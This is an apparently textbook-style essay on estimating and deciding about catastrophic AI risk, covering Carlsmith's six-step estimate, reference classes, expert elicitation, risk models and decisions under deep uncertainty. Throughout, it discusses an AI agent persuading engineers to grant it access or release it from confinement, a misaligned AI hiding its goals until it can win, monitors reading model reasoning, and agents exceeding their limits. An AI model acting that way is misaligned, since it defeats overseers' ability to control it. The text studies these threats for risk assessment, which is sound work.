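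Barrett and colleagues list eight examples of relevant evidence. Two concern the growth of AI capabilities, four concern an AI's goals, and the other two concern how an AI could gain power and how fast it is compared with human institutions. The examples about goals include experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal when conditions changed, but these used narrow systems, and researchers disagree about whether the results apply to language models. The list is only a sample, but its evidence for the growth of capabilities is much more direct than its evidence for a takeover.

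The "irreversible" subclaim is partly true by definition, since nobody gets a second try after extinction. The other part, that people would have no usable warning, needs evidence. Misbehaviour by current agents is some evidence against it, because it has already given people a warning. Defenders of the book's argument can reply that developers may learn to suppress visible misbehaviour in weaker systems without correcting the goals of stronger ones.

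In the trial, all four simplifications behind the argument were also judged true enough to be useful, although a possible objection was noted to the idea that capability will keep growing with computing power and data. One of the four is that people should model AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as seeking power. Another is that a powerful misaligned AI will hide its goals until it is confident of winning.

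These two simplifications are hard to test together. If agents seize power, that confirms they seek it, but if they don't, they may be waiting. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem with current systems. According to METR, the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors had a good chance of noticing a hidden plan. The lack of known attempts to gain long-term power is therefore real evidence about those models, but it would be much weaker evidence about a model that could plan without leaving a readable trace.

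The team found the method harder to complete than to start. They didn't have time to produce a Personal Understanding Statement, in which a decision-maker shows they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They also suspected that nobody could dismiss every significant objection to the argument, which would probably make it impossible to account fully for the remaining doubt. Even for RobotCorp, where they wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding, they did not try the tests on anyone.

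Barrett and colleagues conclude that their method works even for an argument this uncertain. But one of them developed the method, and they only sketched how it applies to the book, so an independent team might be less satisfied. The trial supports only the narrower conclusion that people can break even a very speculative argument into parts and see which ones lack support. Barrett and colleagues also noticed that the international treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose requires two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must act now. They think the book argues for these far less fully.

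### Whether good models would be too complex

Breaking an argument into parts helps only if someone can evaluate the parts. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue that rigorous evaluation may be very hard. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. They name the hypothesis after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

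Kovarik and colleagues explain their approach with a rocket that points straight at the Moon. A critic objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model can help settle this dispute without much detail, as long as it includes the Moon's motion. In the same way, a model can't be used to evaluate an argument for extinction risk from AI if it leaves out something the argument depends on. The paper takes a representative argument and lists five conditions that an informative model must satisfy.

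1. Someone has at least tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the real situation.
2. The things people care about are not built in as simple labels. A model in which the AI chooses between "help" and "harm" fails this condition.
3. The AI can change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
4. Human extinction is a possible outcome.
5. The model includes at least one of four features that could let the AI get round restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly to what it does.

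To prove anything, researchers also need a model simple enough for experts to find a strategy for a given goal and show that it is close to the best. Toy problems are simple enough but leave out the important features, while the real world is far too complicated to solve. Because each condition seems to add complexity, Kovarik and colleagues think a model that meets all five may be impossible to analyse. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the disaster under study. They conclude that the risk might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

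One way an AI might get around its restrictions is by persuading people to act for it. A model of this has to include people who respond to the AI much as real people would. The bound from Bayesian persuasion is easy to calculate only because it leaves out most of those responses.

But the argument is more limited than the word "invisible" suggests. Kovarik and colleagues show only that an informative model might be too complex, not that it must be. They assume an AI capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may never exist, and they don't ask how much optimisation would be dangerous. Their conclusion is therefore little help in judging whether a particular coding agent could talk a particular engineer into widening its access. They also accept that a model too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

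A bound can sometimes avoid the complexity as well, as it did for atmospheric ignition. An organisation could make a similarly pessimistic assumption, that the AI persuades every person it talks to, and then check whether those people could together release it. If they couldn't, the organisation could rule out that route without a model of human psychology. It would still need to check whether the AI could reach someone else through them.

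Kovarik and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers might be able to divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. The conversion of the escape argument relies on the same approach, and it works only to the extent that the parts are independent. An agent with a strong reason to seek access could choose whom to ask and when, so a study that assigns engineers to it at random might underestimate its chances of getting approval. Researchers could look for such effects by testing two steps together. For example, they could let the agent choose which of several engineers to approach, then compare the approval rate with the rate under random assignment.

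## Estimating probabilities without precedents

An analyst estimating the probability that an AI will talk an engineer into giving it access has no past cases to count. By contrast, an insurer can price car cover by counting past crashes, and a drug regulator who worries about liver damage already knows what it looks like and how to find it in a trial. In the United States, aviation regulators require failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight.

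Analysts estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by comparing it with things that have happened, dividing it into steps and estimating each one, or asking people with relevant knowledge. All three methods can produce a precise figure from very little evidence, so it helps to know how each tends to go wrong.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar to the new one. The analyst divides the number of times the event happened by the number of times it could have happened, then adjusts the result for known differences. An escape by persuasion fits several reference classes, which give very different starting rates.

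One comparison is confidence fraud, in which the victim hands something over after hearing a false story. A 2017 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that about 16 per cent of American adults had been defrauded within a year. Another is the recruitment of insiders by foreign spies. In a study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Around four million Americans held security clearances towards the end of that period. If roughly that many held them throughout, fewer than one cleared person in a million became a known spy in a typical year.

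For the 200 gatekeepers in the earlier example, the estimated risk depends heavily on which of these classes is used. If each gatekeeper has an independent 16 per cent chance of giving way within a year, at least one release is practically certain. If each has a one in a million chance, the probability of any release is about 1 in 5,000.

There are good arguments for both classes, though neither argument comes from the data. Someone worried about escape can say that a gatekeeper who releases an AI, like a fraud victim and unlike most spies, will probably believe it is the right thing to do. A sceptic can say that gatekeepers resemble cleared staff, because their employer has vetted them, told them what to refuse and threatened them with serious consequences.

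The rates also depend on what counts as an opportunity. Most people with clearances never meet a foreign recruiter, whereas an engineer may talk to an AI agent every day, so the rate per attempt may be more relevant than the rate per person. To use invented figures, if recruiters seriously approached 3,000 cleared Americans a year and fraudsters contacted the average adult 500 times, about 1 in 1,000 approaches would produce a spy and about 1 in 3,000 contacts would produce a fraud victim. The gap between the classes would shrink from more than 100,000-fold to threefold, and the insiders would now look easier to persuade.

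Earlier technologies form a third class. None has yet ended human control of the world, but a count of zero doesn't mean that the probability is zero. A traditional way to handle this is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event next time as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* cases. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we considered every possible rate equally likely. If we count 20 powerful technologies, it gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, for the next one. If we count 200, it gives about 0.5 per cent. The history is the same in both cases, and only our view of what makes a separate technology has changed.

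History offers evidence on whether people can correct their mistakes, though this class, too, bears on the loss of human control rather than on persuasion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) notes that high-profile accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that more countries would have nuclear weapons by 2021 than actually did, and that the weapons would have been used more. Incidents with AI might likewise lead to product recalls and new laws. But people would have less time to react if AI improved very quickly, and cautious developers might lose business to less cautious ones.

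The typical failure of this method is that people choose the reference class that suits what they already believe. An analyst can make this harder by naming several classes before looking up the rates, stating what counts as an opportunity in each, and reporting the full range of rates. For escape by persuasion, the range will be very wide, but it is more informative than a single rate that depends mainly on which class the analyst chose.

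### Carlsmith's six steps

Decomposition lets an analyst estimate the probability of an event without finding a single comparable one. The analyst lists the steps that lead to the event, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. Carlsmith used this method in 2021 to make his original estimates for the claim that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how well the future could realistically go.

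| Step, given the ones above it | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65 |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80 |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40 |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65 |
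| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 |

The product is about 5 per cent. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest increases in the individual numbers are enough to double the result. Raising the first five by 6 to 12 points each, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, gives just over 10 per cent.

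Any six-step estimate has this sensitivity. Six steps at 80 per cent each give

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or 26 per cent, while six steps at 60 per cent each give under 5 per cent. Two people could disagree by only 20 points on every step, which might not feel like much of a disagreement, and differ more than fivefold in their conclusions.

Persuasion plays only a small part in the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes the first step, which lists persuasion and manipulation as one example of a task that brings power, alongside scientific research, engineering and political strategy. A reader can therefore reject escape by persuasion and lower the estimate only a little, as with Dung's argument.

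Decomposition also lets a critic show which numbers an objection should change. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for this kind of catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis don't establish it. Someone who finds this convincing might lower the probability of the fourth step from 65 to 10 per cent, which would reduce the total to about 0.8 per cent. A smaller reduction would also be reasonable, since a claim can be true even if its best-known defences fail.

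### What multiplication gets wrong

One objection to this method is that people treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and we think the two are equally likely. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster is 90 per cent likely, and if it is easy, each is 30 per cent likely. Each step taken alone is then 60 per cent likely, so careless multiplication gives under 5 per cent. The correct answer is

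0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27,

or 27 per cent. The multiplication rule isn't at fault here, because it requires the probability of each step given the earlier ones. After five steps have gone badly, AI is almost certainly the hard kind, so the sixth should get about 90 per cent. Carlsmith acknowledges that people find it difficult to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true and to revise their later estimates by enough.

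A related objection is that cautious people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps gets a lower overall probability. If nobody goes above 80 per cent for any step, a six-step argument can't get more than 26 per cent, and splitting the same argument into twelve steps lowers the maximum to 7 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to counter it by restating his argument with fewer premises and by estimating the chance that things go well, then adjusting his numbers until the versions agreed. He also points out that using very few premises can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many things have to happen. The conjunction fallacy also inflates estimates, by making a detailed story seem more likely than it is.

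The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second step. Carlsmith therefore calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. He adds that he would still be a lot less worried if one of the premises proved false, so he doesn't think the other routes account for most of the danger. But the estimates are lower bounds only if the probabilities for the steps are right. If each of six probabilities is 10 per cent too high, their product is 77 per cent too high, which could easily outweigh the missing routes.

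Carlsmith also had two doubts about his argument as a whole. First, the future he described seemed to him very specific, and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong. Second, the people he discussed these questions with most were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but admitted that he could do so only hazily. The first doubt relies on a reference class, so breaking the argument into steps hasn't avoided the problem of choosing one.

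### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists. Nuclear regulators use it for accidents that are too rare to count. One common procedure, the IDEA protocol, takes its name from the words investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate. The experts then compare their reasons and make second private estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence.

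Experts who give only a single number tend to be overconfident. In the full version of the protocol, the organisers therefore ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The organisers can also check calibration, which is whether events an expert calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. This requires questions with known answers, so calibration on ordinary questions has to stand in for calibration on unprecedented ones.

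The method of combining estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. If three people put a risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the mean is 3.7 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. The highest estimate accounts for most of the mean, but raising it to 90 per cent would not change the median.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large exercise of this kind on threats to humanity, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). They spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds.

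| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster (%) | Median AI expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38 | 3 |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1 | 12 |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to close the gap. Each side can point to a possible bias in the other. People who specialise in AI risk may have chosen the subject because they already thought the danger was high, while superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where the world usually changes slowly.

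The tournament also asked for forecasts about the next few years. When the institute checked these in 2025, it found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent.

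By Bayes' rule, this result favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 3.7 to 1. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because two people can agree that AI is improving quickly and still disagree about whether it will try to take control, or succeed if it does. Across the tournament, people who did better on the short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about the long term, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide which group to believe about 2100.

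### When two groups of experts disagree

A much smaller study shows how such disagreements can arise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues wanted to connect a test score with a real danger. They told cybersecurity experts the hardest problem that an imaginary language model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in producing malware for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance without the model at 25 per cent.

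The experts thought that the models available at the time would raise the chance to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. These figures come from very few people. The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers had to exclude the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts had fifteen minutes for each of the five puzzles.

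The experts worked in two groups and reached different conclusions. For the second-hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group whose answers counted gave final estimates of 55, 60 and 60 per cent, while the two in the other group both gave 33. The average is about 48 per cent, which is well away from any of their estimates.

The group with higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The group with lower estimates thought that real malware development is messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Testing models on more puzzles wouldn't settle this dispute. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few.

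Discussion can also make a group look more certain than it should. On the easiest puzzle, one expert began at 75 per cent and moved to 30 after seeing the others' estimates, which were close to 25. The procedure worked as intended if the expert had misread the question, but if there was a good reason for the higher number, the final estimates barely reflected it. The two groups saw the same information and followed the same steps, so an organiser who had run only one of them would have reported fairly good agreement.

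An elicitation about persuasion would probably have the same problem. Experts could accept that an AI moves strangers' opinions by 13 points and still disagree completely about what this means for an engineer with a duty to refuse. Some would see the result as evidence of general persuasive skill, while others would think it applies only to people with little at stake. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement about whether the result generalizes, which is the question that most needs an experiment.

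### A combined method

The three methods can make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine them in six stages:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios that represent a larger area of risk.
2. Divide each one into the number of people who might attempt it, the attempts each would make in a year, the steps of an attempt and the damage from a success.
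3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using base rates and case histories where they exist.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much an AI could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

In the last stage, a computer repeatedly picks a value for each quantity from the range the experts consider plausible and calculates the resulting damage, to produce a distribution of outcomes. The result is a statement such as "a 10 per cent chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year", which a regulator could compare with a limit. The researchers regard this as a major advantage over words like "significant", which are compatible with almost any outcome. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays the same, something in the model is wrong.

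The method also deals with one of the objections to Carlsmith's estimate, because it can include several routes. If the routes are independent and have probabilities *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) …

Routes often share steps, however, and the calculation has to allow for this. In the software company's threat model, the AI can get access by persuasion or by technical means, but both routes require the same aims and the same ability to do harm. If all the premises have a probability of 0.7, each route on its own has a probability of 0.24. Treating the two as independent gives 42 per cent for at least one of them. Counting the shared premises only once gives

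0.7² × [1 − (1 − 0.7²)²] ≈ 0.36,

or 36 per cent. Leaving out the technical route would have made the estimate too low, and treating it as wholly separate would have made it too high.

Murray and colleagues admit several simplifications. Their formulas could include an allowance for routes that nobody has thought of, but they set it to zero. They assume that some quantities are independent when they probably aren't, such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds. Their simulation tends to understate the danger from very rare and very large losses. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so they tried saving time by having a language model play the part of several cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of how much an AI that had mastered the Cybench puzzles would help attackers tended to be much lower than the human experts' estimates.

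The researchers have tested the method thoroughly only on cyberattacks, where there are incident reports and experienced specialists. In one check, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it depended on the field having enough shared knowledge for an expert to recognize a wrong number. The researchers believe the method would also work for loss of control, although they note that this risk has no baseline because it doesn't exist without AI. It is hard to see who could recognize a false estimate of how often an AI would persuade someone to help it escape.

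### Invented disasters and insurers

Every model of this kind starts with scenarios, and analysts tend to choose ones that resemble past events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) calls this the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. The paper proposes that people systematically invent disaster scenarios and pass them to specialists, who estimate how likely and costly each would be.

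Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US government already runs with insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but the description is specific enough for an insurer to look up which buildings and workers it covers nearby and estimate its losses. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask for a probability. An agency would publish the story with the estimates, then commission another and repeat the process, gradually building a list of imagined disasters.

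They use a simple model from insurance to show what an analyst who never speculates would miss. If an imagined event happens at a rate *λ* per year and costs *ξ* on average, its expected annual cost is *λ* × *ξ*. An analyst who has only a chance *π* of thinking of the event without help will, on average, underestimate the total by

(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*.

An event that happens once in 200 years and costs $10 billion has an expected cost of $50 million a year. An analyst with a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the event would leave out $40 million of that on average.

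This result assumes that the specialists' estimates are right on average, although they have no real disaster to check them against. If they usually exaggerate, each new story adds to the error in the total. Carpenter and colleagues' main protection against this is to have one group write the stories and another estimate their probabilities. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing is a poor judge of how likely it is. An underwriter who didn't write the story can approach it sceptically and give it a very low probability.

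An insurer needs a scenario's details, such as the street corner and the hour, to estimate the cost of an attack, but the useful probability is that of any attack of the same kind. Someone has to decide which attacks count as the same kind, much as an analyst has to decide what belongs in a reference class. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail a scenario needs for judging how severe and how frequent such events would be.

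For the software company, a writer could describe an agent that talks an engineer into giving it permanent access to the customer database. The company's security staff could probably estimate the damage quite well, because databases have leaked before, but they would be much less sure of the probability. The exercise might still uncover a permission that nobody had thought to remove, which would be useful even if nobody believed the probability estimate. *Dark Speculation* proposes this process and gives a mathematical model of it, but nobody yet knows how well it would work for AI.

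### Problems nobody has solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and several of its authors also worked on the six-stage method. According to the paper, most current risk models assume that their quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others, because its abilities tend to improve together. Including these links quickly becomes unmanageable, since the number of pairs that might be related rises from 10 in a model with five quantities to 45 in a model with ten.

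More detail can therefore make a model less reliable. Each extra step needs an estimate, and if the evidence is thin, the final figure may depend heavily on guesses. The workshop's participants doubted that the available data justify very complex models. They also worried that estimates covering just a few scenarios may be only lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

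Validating these models is harder still, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Flood modelers, by contrast, can check their work against records of past floods. For loss of control, there aren't even historical analogues to show whether the list of scenarios is reasonably complete. The workshop did not settle whether superforecasters could replace specialists on such technical questions. Language models that play the part of experts are cheaper than either, but then the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

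Jackson and colleagues recommend building several different models and comparing them. Two models might produce very different estimates of the expected damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all that a decision requires. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. The software company could ask experts to predict how often its engineers will approve a request they should refuse, and then run an experiment to check. If the experts were badly wrong about that step, there would be little reason to trust their estimates for steps that nobody can test.

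### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of these estimates in policy. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three possible foundations for a probability: past frequencies, theory and personal judgement. They argue that no reference class is similar enough for past frequencies to be useful, and that AI has no equivalent of the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. Only personal judgement remains, and they see no good reason for a government to restrict what people may do based on a guess that others can't check.

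A good forecasting record is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 events whose true probability is one in a million. Normally none of them will happen, so the scores add up to 100 × 0.01², or 0.01. Raising a single forecast from 50 to 60 per cent for an event that does happen lowers the total by 0.09, nine times as much. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every small risk by a factor of 10,000 and still rank near the top.

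The usual reply is that a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a second approver would cost the software company $50,000 a year and would reliably prevent a $10 million loss. If the company decides the approver isn't worth the cost, it is acting as if the annual chance of that loss were below 0.5 per cent. An unstated estimate is no more reliable than a stated one, and it is harder to criticise. Carlsmith publishes his numbers for a similar reason. He asks readers to hold them very lightly, but thinks they make it easier to disagree productively than a phrase like "significant risk" would.

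This is a good reason to state an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate any better. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that the company's decision shows only whether it has placed the risk above or below 0.5 per cent, while a single published figure may suggest that somebody knows much more than that. If every reasonable method gave an estimate between 2 and 20 per cent, the company should pay for the second approver, whichever estimate was right. But if the estimates range from one in a million to 16 per cent, as the rates for spies and fraud victims do, they fall on both sides of 0.5 per cent, and the company has to decide without knowing which side the risk is on.

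## Deciding when the probability is unknown

The software company has to decide who may widen its agent's access even if nobody can narrow the estimates of the risk. Governments face a similar problem when they write rules for AI. People have developed several ways to choose without an agreed probability, and they often lead to different decisions.

### Why a bare possibility settles nothing

Someone who wants to keep an advanced AI confined can argue that it might talk its way out and cause a catastrophe. But someone who wants to release it can argue that a terrible pandemic might begin next year, and that only this AI, with full access to laboratories, would find a treatment in time. If a possible catastrophe were enough to reject an option, we would have to reject both releasing the AI and confining it.

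Attaching a tiny probability to each catastrophe doesn't help if the numbers are guesses. A one-in-a-million chance of an escape that kills 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If someone else puts the chance of an equally deadly pandemic at two in a million, the expected death toll from confinement is 16,000, and the recommendation reverses.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls claims of this kind mere-possibility arguments. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, considers fears about nanotechnology and finds that standard risk analysis has little to contribute, because its tools suit other, better-defined problems. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, proposes a procedure with five steps:

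1. Look for mere-possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make each argument more specific or to refute it.
3. Apply two symmetry tests. One asks whether the action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect, and the other asks whether the same effect could just as plausibly come about without the action.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by their novelty, whether they have limits in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
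5. Imagine looking back on the decision from different futures, and choose an action that would be defensible in all of them.

In the first step, the pandemic argument is a rival to the escape argument. In the second, the escape argument does fairly well because analysts can turn it into a threat model and check parts of it. The pandemic argument loses some force because the AI may not need to be free to help. If it can describe a treatment in text and scientists can test it, the argument supports consulting the AI but not releasing it.

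The symmetry tests weaken both arguments. A released AI might prevent a catastrophe, for instance by defending people against a more dangerous system. But its developers confined it because they didn't know whether to trust it, and current agents have exceeded their limits often enough that harm is more than an arbitrary guess. The same harm might also occur without this release if another company has a similar system. Similarly, other scientists might find the pandemic treatment using other tools.

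In the fourth step, the escape of a superintelligence has all three marks of seriousness. It would be new, it might be worldwide and permanent, and it could disrupt power grids and financial markets. A pandemic also spreads worldwide and disrupts complex systems, but pandemics have happened before and eventually end. The software company's agent is much less worrying if drills show that staff can withdraw its access within an hour. This step is biased towards the status quo, since a new technology will nearly always look more novel than doing without it.

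The last step favours a compromise in which the AI advises scientists from confinement. If a pandemic still killed many people, the developers could say that they had used the AI's help and kept the option of giving it more access later. Releasing it after a persuasive conversation and then losing control would be much harder to defend. Hansson's procedure shows which possibilities deserve further work and which ones an opponent can counter with an equally plausible one, though it doesn't produce a probability.

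### Choosing across many futures

Analysts face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on the possible outcomes, the model or the probabilities. Robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, is meant for such cases. Analysts start with several plans and simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, instead of finding the best plan for a single predicted future. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails badly, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They prefer a plan that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is excellent in the expected future and disastrous in others.

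Suppose, for example, that the software company can let one engineer approve the agent's requests for wider access, require two engineers to approve them, or refuse every request. The table gives invented annual losses in millions of dollars, including the value of work the agent can't do without wider access.

| Option | Weak persuasion | Above-expert persuasion | Near-irresistible persuasion | Worst loss | Largest regret |
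|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer approves | 0 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Two engineers approve | 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Nobody can approve | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A company that judges each option by its worst loss will ban approvals, because it can then never lose more than $8 million. A company can instead judge options by regret, which is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available under the same assumption. For example, if persuasion is weak, a ban costs $8 million when the company could have lost nothing, so the ban's regret is $8 million. A company that wants to make its largest regret as small as possible will require two engineers to approve each request.

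Under the worst-case rule, the most extreme assumption on the list determines the decision, even if there is hardly any evidence for it. The regret rule also counts the losses from unnecessary caution, but adding an option that the company would never choose can change the result. Suppose an insurer offers an expensive policy that would leave the company with a loss of 14 under the first two assumptions and 0 under the third. The largest regrets of the original options become 20, 12 and 8, and the rule now selects a ban. The policy's largest regret is 14, so the company wouldn't buy it.

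In robust decision making, the company would decide how large a loss it could tolerate. If it could absorb $5 million a year, requiring two engineers would keep losses within that limit under two of the three assumptions. Requiring one engineer would do so under only one, and a ban under none. If a loss above $10 million would bankrupt the company, it would have a good reason to choose the ban.

The company can also calculate which probabilities would change its decision. A ban has a lower expected loss than requiring two approvers only if the chance of near-irresistible persuasion is above about 60 to 64 per cent, depending on how the company divides the remaining probability. Relying on one engineer has the lowest expected loss only if the company is more than 80 per cent sure that persuasion is weak. People who disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred may therefore still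 agree on requiring two approvers. This method works only if the estimated losses are roughly right, and the company may be as unsure of those as it is of the probabilities.

### A precautionary principle that can guide action

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle. It rules out one excuse for delay, but it doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is enough or which measure to take.

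A usable version has to specify the damage, the evidence and the response. For the software company, it could be:

*If granting a request could cause damage that the company could not repair within a month, and people have observed each step towards that damage at least separately, the company must take the cheapest measure that blocks the route, unless that measure meets the same two conditions.*

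This version would probably require a second approver. People have been talked into granting access they should have refused, agents have exceeded their limits, and some stolen data can never be recovered. A second approver may slow the company's work but is unlikely to cause irreparable damage.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong forms of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because there are risks on all sides. A rule against anything that might cause a catastrophe would forbid both releasing the AI and confining it, because either might cause one. The final clause of the company's rule avoids this contradiction, but the rule then doesn't settle what to do when both the action and the precaution could cause irreparable damage. The company has to compare them in some other way.

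The evidence condition can also be challenged. Nobody has observed near-irresistible persuasion, so the company's rule would require no precautions against it. Someone who accepts the escape argument will say that evidence of this danger would come too late. But if the company dropped the condition, any story about an irreparable disaster could trigger the rule.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

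People who write about AI regulation have a similar disagreement. Many want governments to have good evidence of a harm before they restrict a technology. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this demand in the title of an essay, *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. The demand is reasonable because rules cost money, may be hard to repeal, and can take attention away from a real danger if they are aimed at an imagined one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using guessed probabilities in policy is similar.

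In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is essential but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They compare current calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns by tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation by stressing uncertainty. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes one is acting in bad faith.

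More importantly, Casper and colleagues argue that waiting does not produce evidence by itself, because developers hold much of the relevant information and may have little reason to publish it. They therefore think the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks.

Suppose that across the industry, ten engineers a year grant an agent access they should have refused, and each case has an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that a regulator hears of none is

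0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so a quiet year is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If companies had to report such cases and 80 per cent reached the regulator, the chance of hearing of none would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A quiet year would then be very reassuring. But a company can report only the cases it notices, and an engineer who still believes the agent was right won't think there is anything to report.

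Some supporters of evidence-based policy don't want governments to wait for more evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help generate evidence as well as use it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference help establish what researchers agree on. The remaining dispute is mainly about what governments may require before anyone has shown serious harm. A duty to report incidents is easier to justify on limited evidence than a ban, because it burdens developers less and the reports can show whether to keep it.

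### Thresholds fixed in advance

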